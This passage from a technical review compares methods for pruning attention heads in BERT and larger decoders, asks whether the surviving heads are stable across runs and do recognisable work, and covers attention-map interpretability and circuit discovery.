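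On SST-5, complementary pruning leads more clearly, by 2.6 points with 26 heads. But it starts from a BERT already fine-tuned on the task and then trains it again, while subset pruning starts from the pre-trained model. The extra training could account for some of the lead. A fairer test of diversity would be to keep the heads with the highest gradient scores, without grouping, and give them the same fine-tuning. Livertovsky and colleagues do not report this test.

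Progress since 2019 seems small when methods are compared at equal size. In the 2021 comparison, the 2019 gates of Voita and colleagues reached 81.0% on MNLI with 24 heads and 81.7% with 36. Complementary pruning reached 81.8% with 28 heads, about half a point better at equal size, though it used a slightly different version of BERT. How much Greedy-Gnorm improves on the older methods is unknown.

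### Different sets with similar results

Methods that do about equally well can choose very different heads. In one run on SST-5, complementary pruning and subset pruning each kept 69 of BERT-base's 144 heads and had 36 in common, while two random sets of that size would share about 33. With half the heads left, the two methods' average accuracies differ by only 1.7 points, so many different halves of BERT's heads seem to be good enough once the weights can adapt. The methods agreed more clearly when each kept 26 heads, sharing 11 compared with about 5 by chance.

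Livertovsky and colleagues attribute the difference to subset pruning's bias towards the layers nearest the output, where it kept most of its heads on SST-5. Li and colleagues observed the opposite on MNLI, where subset pruning removed heads from layers 10 to 12 first and mostly kept those in layers 3 to 7. The bias therefore can't be general to the method, and may depend on the task.

In large decoders, choosing heads by layer can beat choosing them by score. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, removed the queries and keys from the top 8 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. In those layers, each token receives only its own value vector, multiplied by a factor they chose by trial. Without retraining, the model averaged 31.1 on five text-generation tasks, compared with 20.6 for the best method that scored individual heads and removed the same share of heads, and 43.1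 for the intact model. The comparison between the two pruning methods isn't fully equal, because Liu and Liu's method keeps the value and output matrices. When they also pruned feed-forward blocks to match the number of parameters removed, the average was still 29.1.

Researchers also still use trained gates, now often on models whose weights they freeze. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) trains one gate per head of a language model with the objective

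max(0, L(gated) − L(original) − ln r) + λ Σₕ σ(aₕ)

where aₕ is the gate's trainable number and r is the increase in perplexity that the user will accept. The first term is zero as long as the loss stays within that limit, so the method can close gates freely until then. With r = 1, the setting in the experiments, any increase in the loss counts against the pruned model.

Repeating such a search shows that many different sets of heads can be sufficient. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) trained gates on frozen Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, ten times for each model and task. They applied a slight pressure to close the gates and recorded which ones stayed at least half open. In the smallest model, on questions about syntax, 72.1% of heads stayed open in at least one run but only 1.2% in all ten. We would expect this if many heads have duplicates and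 chance determines which copy stays open. The selection varied less on mathematics problems, where 38.3% of the same model's heads stayed open in all ten runs.

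## Whether the important heads are stable and do recognisable work

If many different sets of heads are good enough, we may learn little about what a head does from the fact that it survived a round of pruning. However, Voita and colleagues found that in translation models, the heads with recognisable roles were the last to be pruned. If BERT works the same way, separate pruning runs should keep mostly the same heads, and other heads should be poor substitutes for them.

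### Pruning the same model five times

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, tested both predictions on BERT-base with all nine GLUE tasks. They fine-tuned the model five times per task, starting from the same pre-trained weights but with a different random initialisation of the classifier. They scored heads by gradient, as Michel and colleagues had done, and gave each feed-forward block a similar score. Then they removed the lowest-scoring heads and feed-forward blocks step by step, for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original performance, which left about half the heads.

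They measured agreement between the five runs with Fleiss' kappa. For each head, one takes every pair of runs and checks whether both kept the head or both removed it. Five runs make ten pairs, so a head that survives in four runs has six pairs that agree, or 0.6. Let A be the average of this figure over all 144 heads and p the share of heads that survive. Chance alone would produce an agreement of C, and kappa measures how far A exceeds it:

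C = p² + (1 − p)²
κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A kappa of 1 means every run kept the same heads, and 0 means the runs agreed no more than expected by chance. Prasanna and colleagues found values from 0.15 to 0.32, depending on the task. When half the heads survive, C is 0.5, so these values mean two runs agreed on only about 58% to 66% of the heads. Their Cochran's Q test, which did not find the five sets significantly similar, adds little because it compares how many heads each run kept, not which ones.

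All five runs started with the same pre-trained heads, so differences in pre-training can't explain the disagreement. The runs may disagree because most heads score low at any step. Prasanna and colleagues note that pruning any of these low-scoring heads would work about equally well, so small differences between runs can determine which heads are removed.

### Replacing the survivors with other heads

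For each selected subnetwork (the heads and feed-forward blocks that survived pruning), Prasanna and colleagues built two others of the same size. One was a random sample of the whole model. The other combined the components that pruning had removed with enough random survivors to match the size. They tested each subnetwork as it was, then reset its weights to their pre-trained values, fine-tuned it and tested it again. The table shows average percentage accuracy over the five runs.

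| Subnetwork | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 84 | 92 | 93 | 84 | 63 |
| Selected, before retraining | 76 | 83 | 84 | 77 | 57 |
| Random, before retraining | 64 | 69 | 69 | 48 | 51 |
| Rejected plus filler, before retraining | 60 | 63 | 62 | 43 | 49 |
| Selected, retrained | 80 | 89 | 87 | 77 | 58 |
| Random, retrained | 79 | 84 | 89 | 68 | 56 |
| Rejected plus filler, retrained | 80 | 77 | 86 | 68 | 59 |

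Before retraining, the selected components score 12 points higher than random ones on MNLI. After retraining, that gap shrinks to one point, and on SST-2 the random components are slightly ahead. Prasanna and colleagues conclude that random subnetworks mostly match the selected ones, which holds for MNLI and SST-2 but not for QNLI, where the random ones are 5 points behind, or MRPC, where they are 9 points behind and do no better than a model that always answers "yes". The rejected subnetworks also usually include some selected components, because the selected subnetworks mostly kept more than half of the model and left too few rejected components to fill another subnetwork of the same size.

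Pre-training matters more than the choice of components. The rejected subnetworks averaged 67 over the nine tasks after retraining, while same-sized subnetworks with random starting weights averaged 52. Prasanna and colleagues infer that most of pre-trained BERT is potentially useful for fine-tuning, including the parts that pruning removes.

The choice of what to keep had a more lasting effect when pruning removed the smallest individual weights across the model than when it removed whole heads and feed-forward blocks. After retraining, the model reached 84% on MNLI with the selected weights, 76% with random ones and 62% with the rejected ones. Whole heads and feed-forward blocks therefore seem more interchangeable than individual weights.

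### Components that survive every time

Some components survived in all five runs for a task. For most tasks they made up only 10% to 26% of the model's weights, and after retraining they scored about 10 points below the full model on average. On MNLI they scored 34% without retraining, about the same as guessing, and 76% with it. The surviving components therefore can't do the fine-tuned model's work without being retrained.

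Prasanna and colleagues compared these components with equally small sets of other components. On six of the nine tasks, the other sets did nearly as well. But on three of those six (MRPC, RTE and WNLI, a small task about what pronouns refer to), no set did much better than always giving the same answer, so there was little performance to compare. The table shows scores after retraining for the other six of the nine tasks. The figures for CoLA and STS-B are correlations multiplied by 100, so guessing would score about 0.

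| Components | MNLI | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survived in all five runs | 76 | 84 | 87 | 83 | 49 | 80 |
| Random | 75 | 85 | 83 | 76 | 15 | 12 |
| Least likely to survive | 77 | 83 | 87 | 57 | 13 | 13 |

The evidence is evenly split. On MNLI, SST-2 and QQP, it makes little difference which components remain after pruning. On QNLI, CoLA and STS-B, the components that always survive perform much better than the rest, even though every set was retrained in the same way. These sets include feed-forward blocks as well as heads, so the advantage may not come from the heads.

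Heads and feed-forward blocks also affect each other's survival. About 22% of heads remained when Prasanna and colleagues pruned heads alone, but 49% when they pruned both. They suggest that a model with fewer feed-forward blocks has to rely more on its heads. A simpler explanation is that both kinds of pruning count towards the same 10% limit on lost performance, so removing feed-forward blocks leaves less room to remove heads.

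### What the surviving heads attend to

To test whether the heads that always survive follow linguistic structure, Prasanna and colleagues sorted their attention maps into the five classes of Kovaleva and colleagues. If these heads followed structure beyond adjacency, more of their maps should be heterogeneous. But the correlation between always surviving and having heterogeneous maps was practically zero (0.015). Weighting the maps by vector length, as Kobayashi and colleagues recommend, raised it only to 0.025. The surviving heads had more block and vertical maps than BERT's heads overall.

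This rules out a strong preference for heads with irregular maps. It doesn't show that BERT's grammatical heads are dispensable, because many of them attend mainly to nearby words and would count as diagonal. Prasanna and colleagues did not check whether particular heads, such as the direct-object head 8-10, survived. They say that many important heads are diagonal, "which seems redundant". But BERT-large could answer hardly any questions without its short-range heads, so several of them may be necessary.

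They also compared the surviving heads across tasks. MRPC and QNLI shared more than half, but MRPC overlapped less with QQP, the other paraphrase task, than with MNLI. If half the heads survive for each task, two unrelated sets would also share about half, so overlaps of this size are weak evidence of common mechanisms. Hao and colleagues' attribution scores did correlate between similar tasks, and they come from intact models and don't depend on where pruning stops.

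### Removing heads at random

Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed heads from BERT-base at random, without using importance scores. They then fine-tuned the rest of the model for ten passes through the data and averaged the accuracy over three random selections of heads.

| Heads removed | MNLI | QNLI | QQP | SST-2 |
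|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 91.7 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| 30% | 82.9 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| 50% | 83.0 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| 70% | 80.4 | 86.9 | 89.8 | 90.9 |
| 90% | 75.1 | 81.8 | 87.4 | 87.1 |

BERT lost less than one point on average when a random half of its heads was removed and the model was retrained. Removing half the heads by gradient score without retraining did more harm. Choi and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on MNLI by about six points, to 78.7%. The choice of heads still matters when very few remain. Li and colleagues' subset pruning scored 79.7% on MNLI with 12 heads, while Budhraja and colleagues' random choice scored 75.1% with about 14, although the two studies used different halves of the test data.

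Budhraja and colleagues also removed all the heads from whole layers. Whether they chose top or bottom layers made no consistent difference. In 14 of 16 comparisons, removing the heads from middle layers was worse than removing them from the same number of layers split between top and bottom. Since the middle layers are next to one another, the damage may come from the long gap in attention rather than from anything special about those layers. In line with this, removing the heads from the six odd-numbered layers did less harm than removing them from the top six or the bottom six. On MNLI, however, removing them from the odd-numbered layers left accuracy at 82.0%, one point lower than removing half the heads at random across all layers.

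To find out which heads compensate for the missing ones, they measured how much each remaining head's query, key and value weights changed during fine-tuning. The average change differed by less than 10% between any two layers, so they conclude that the compensation is spread roughly equally. But the size of a weight change is a poor measure of compensation, because researchers normally fine-tune BERT with Adam, which takes steps of similar size for all weights, however large or small their gradients are. Similar changes would therefore be expected even if some heads compensated more than others. The measurement also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which could do some of the compensating.

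Voita and colleagues found that the most important heads in translation models tend to be in the lower layers of self-attention and the upper layers of the attention that links decoder to encoder. To test whether location predicts importance, Budhraja and colleagues kept most heads either in those layers or in the opposite ones, then trained the models further. With half the heads gone, the English–Russian model scored 29.01 BLEU when it kept most of its heads in the supposedly important layers and 29.35 when it kept most of them in the opposite layers. The differences were similarly small at other pruning rates. But the researchers chose heads at random within each layer, so the experiment didn't test the specialised heads themselves and shows only that a head's layer is a poor guide to its importance.

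### Rankings across languages

The ranking of heads can also be stable across languages. In *Contributions of Transformer Attention Heads in Multi- and Cross-lingual Tasks*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned multilingual BERT and XLM-R-base, a similar encoder, to label parts of speech, names and the details of a request. They ranked the heads by gradient separately for each of nine languages. For parts of speech, the rank correlations between languages were 0.67 to 0.87 in multilingual BERT and 0.94 to 0.97 in XLM-R. For names, the correlations in multilingual BERT were lower, down to 0.38 for Hebrew and Urdu.

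These correlations are much higher than the kappas of Prasanna and colleagues, but part of the gap comes from the difference between the measures. If two bell-shaped sets of scores have a rank correlation of 0.8 and we keep the top half of each, the kappa between the two selections is only about 0.6. Repeated scoring may explain another part. Prasanna and colleagues recomputed the scores after every removal, which lets small early differences grow, while Ma and colleagues scored the intact models once.

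Ma and colleagues then removed up to twelve of the lowest-ranked heads and fine-tuned the models again. Part-of-speech tagging improved in 88 of 96 comparisons. In multilingual BERT, the average gain was 0.91 points when the training and test languages differed, and 0.15 when the training data included the test language. Each comparison sets the best of up to twelve pruned versions against a single intact model, so some improvement would appear by luck. Luck can't be the whole explanation, because the best of twelve versions with random heads removed usually scored lower than the intact model.

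In the same control experiment, with English as the source language, removing the highest-ranked heads lowered multilingual BERT's score on names by 1.2 points on average, and removing random heads lowered it by 1.1. The gradient scores can therefore be used to find a few heads whose removal improves the model, but on this task the top-ranked heads were hardly more difficult to replace than average ones. For parts of speech the gap was larger (1.8 points against 0.4), almost entirely because of a 22-point loss when the model trained on English and labelled Japanese.

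Ma and colleagues also ranked the heads by relevance propagation. This gave a similar ranking to gradients but led to slightly smaller gains in recognising names (0.69 points between languages, against 0.81 with gradients).

### Fixed weights and adapting weights

The studies disagree largely because some keep the model's other weights fixed when they remove a head, while others let those weights adapt. Removing a head with the other weights fixed tests whether the trained model depends on it, whereas letting them adapt tests whether the head is hard to replace. A model can depend heavily on a head that further training would easily replace, just as it can depend on a random half of its heads once it has learned to work with them. Prasanna and colleagues' MNLI results show the dependence before retraining and the replaceability after it.

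Voita and colleagues let the weights adapt during pruning, so the specialised heads that survived may have acquired their roles during that process. They also published only one series of pruned models for each dataset, so their results don't show whether a second run would keep the same heads.

Whether the model is a translation model or BERT seems to matter less. Budhraja and colleagues' English–Russian model lost 0.15 BLEU with 60% of its heads removed at random, so translation models also tolerate random pruning if they train further. With 36 of 144 heads left, it lost 0.87 BLEU, while Voita and colleagues' model lost 0.54. The smaller loss may be due to learning which heads to keep, but the training schedules also differed.

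The findings conflict partly because the two papers classify heads differently. Voita and colleagues count attention to the next or previous token as a specialised role. Prasanna and colleagues looked for a preference for heterogeneous maps, a class that excludes such heads. They report that many surviving heads in BERT are diagonal, and these are much the same as Voita and colleagues' positional heads.

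### What a single attention map can hide

Researchers usually infer a head's role from its attention map. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how misleading that can be. It studies small decoders that learn to continue strings of brackets, in which every bracket must close in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "[(])" is not. The obvious method is to attend to the last unclosed bracket, since its type determines which bracket can close next. One might therefore expect every successful model to have a head that does this.

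Their main theorem concerns decoders with two layers, the first of which passes on only each bracket's type and depth. To predict perfectly at any length, the second layer must satisfy a balance condition, meaning that the contributions of an opening bracket and its partner cancel. A completed pair has no effect on what may come next, but if its contributions didn't cancel, inserting the pair enough times would drown out the information about the bracket that is still open. Under mild conditions, and with a large enough feed-forward block, balance is also sufficient.

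Many attention maps satisfy this condition, including a completely even one. Suppose "[" contributes (1, 0) and "(" contributes (0, 1), while the closing brackets contribute the opposite. After "[()", equal attention gives

((1, 0) + (0, 1) + (0, −1)) / 3 = (0.33, 0)

Normalisation scales this to (1, 0), which is what the model would have after "[" alone, so it can predict "]". The attention map doesn't show which bracket matters. When several brackets are open, the model also needs their depths, which the first layer supplies. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these reached over 99% accuracy.

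A second theorem gives a similar result for weights. For any single weight matrix in a sufficiently large random transformer, there are two ways to zero weights across the network that leave this matrix identical in both resulting networks. Yet the two networks can approximate quite different transformers, so inspecting that matrix alone cannot tell them apart. The theorem proves that such networks exist but does not show that ordinary training produces them.

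Wen and colleagues trained two-layer decoders with one head per layer from 40 random starts, and all predicted the closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy. They compared the models' second-layer attention maps on a string of 16 brackets by adding up the squared differences between attention weights. The average difference was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 between random maps. When they restricted the first layer to passing on type and depth in a fixed format, the difference fell to 0.24, so how much the maps vary depends on how much freedom the rest of the model has.

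The bracket models are much simpler than BERT, and their results don't undermine the measured accuracy of grammatical heads such as 8-10. But the results do show that a model can perform a task almost perfectly without any head that visibly carries out the task's obvious solution. The absence of a recognisable pattern is therefore weak evidence that a head does nothing useful.

### Linking role and use in generative models

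In decoders, researchers test what a head seems to do by changing the head and checking whether a behaviour that should depend on it also changes. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. In "A B C A B", an earlier head first adds information about each token to the vector of the next one, so the vector of "C" shows that "B" came before it. At the second "B", the induction head attends to "C" because it followed the first "B", and raises the probability that "C" comes next. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removing induction heads from small attention-only models impairs their ability to learn from examples in the prompt. The mechanism is more complex in larger models.

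A head can show a strong pattern without being important to the model. For *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained decoders of up to a billion parameters and added short copying exercises to the training text for some of them. The exercises made induction heads more active but did not consistently improve learning from examples. Removing the strongest induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads, and the relative loss was largest in models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that the exercises spread induction over more heads, so each one mattered less.

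Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) started instead from a behaviour. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, they searched for its circuit, the smallest part of a model that can produce it. They trained Hard Concrete gates while keeping the model's weights fixed. A closed gate gives a component the values it would have on a slightly altered text with a different answer. They chose this over setting the component to zero because a search with zeros might find a new solution rather than the one the model normally uses.

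Keeping 34 of GPT-2's 144 heads gave 95.8% accuracy on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. In Llama-3.2-1B, 58 of 512 heads remained, and five searches with different random starts selected nearly the same ones. Some of these heads attend to the right name and raise its probability, and others suppress the wrong one, much as in the circuit that earlier researchers found by hand in GPT-2. The descriptions of what each head does are not fully reliable, because the study describes heads 15-6 and 15-13 as attending to the wrong name in one analysis and to the right name in another.

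Fixed weights alone don't guarantee such stable results, since Nam and colleagues' runs on a frozen Llama model of about the same size had very few heads in common on syntax questions. Haider and colleagues' searches may have agreed so much better because they covered a narrower task and used altered texts instead of zeros.

Interventions can also distinguish between heads with similar roles. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) examines retrieval heads, which find information in the prompt. Nearly half of them often served several languages. Other heads both retrieve information and help express it in the language of the answer. Masking these heads lowered the scores of a Qwen and a Llama model more than masking ordinary retrieval heads did.

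None of this shows that another copy of the model would have the same heads. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that circuits such as induction heads recur across models. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured recurrence head by head in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained GPT-like decoders from different random starts, 50 times for each smaller design and five times for each 12-layer one. They then matched each head to the head in the same layer of another copy that had the most similar attention maps. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity between matched heads fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth, then rose towards the last layer.

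Taking the best match makes heads look more stable than they are, and two heads that attend mostly to the first token will match well even if they otherwise differ. Since both effects overstate stability, the instability of the middle layers is probably real. In the deeper layers, the unstable heads also tended to matter more than others in their layer, so a head can be important without a close counterpart in another copy of the model. Training with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient updates, made heads considerably more stable.

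How far this carries over to BERT is uncertain. Pomerants and colleagues found heads in a protein encoder that match repeated segments, so encoders can have comparable mechanisms. Intervention experiments on BERT itself have mostly studied broad classes of heads or measured scores on whole tasks, as when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled two semantic heads. A closer equivalent of the decoder experiments would be to disable head 8-10, hide the verb in sentences with a direct object, and test whether BERT's predictions worsen more than when another head in the same layer is disabled.
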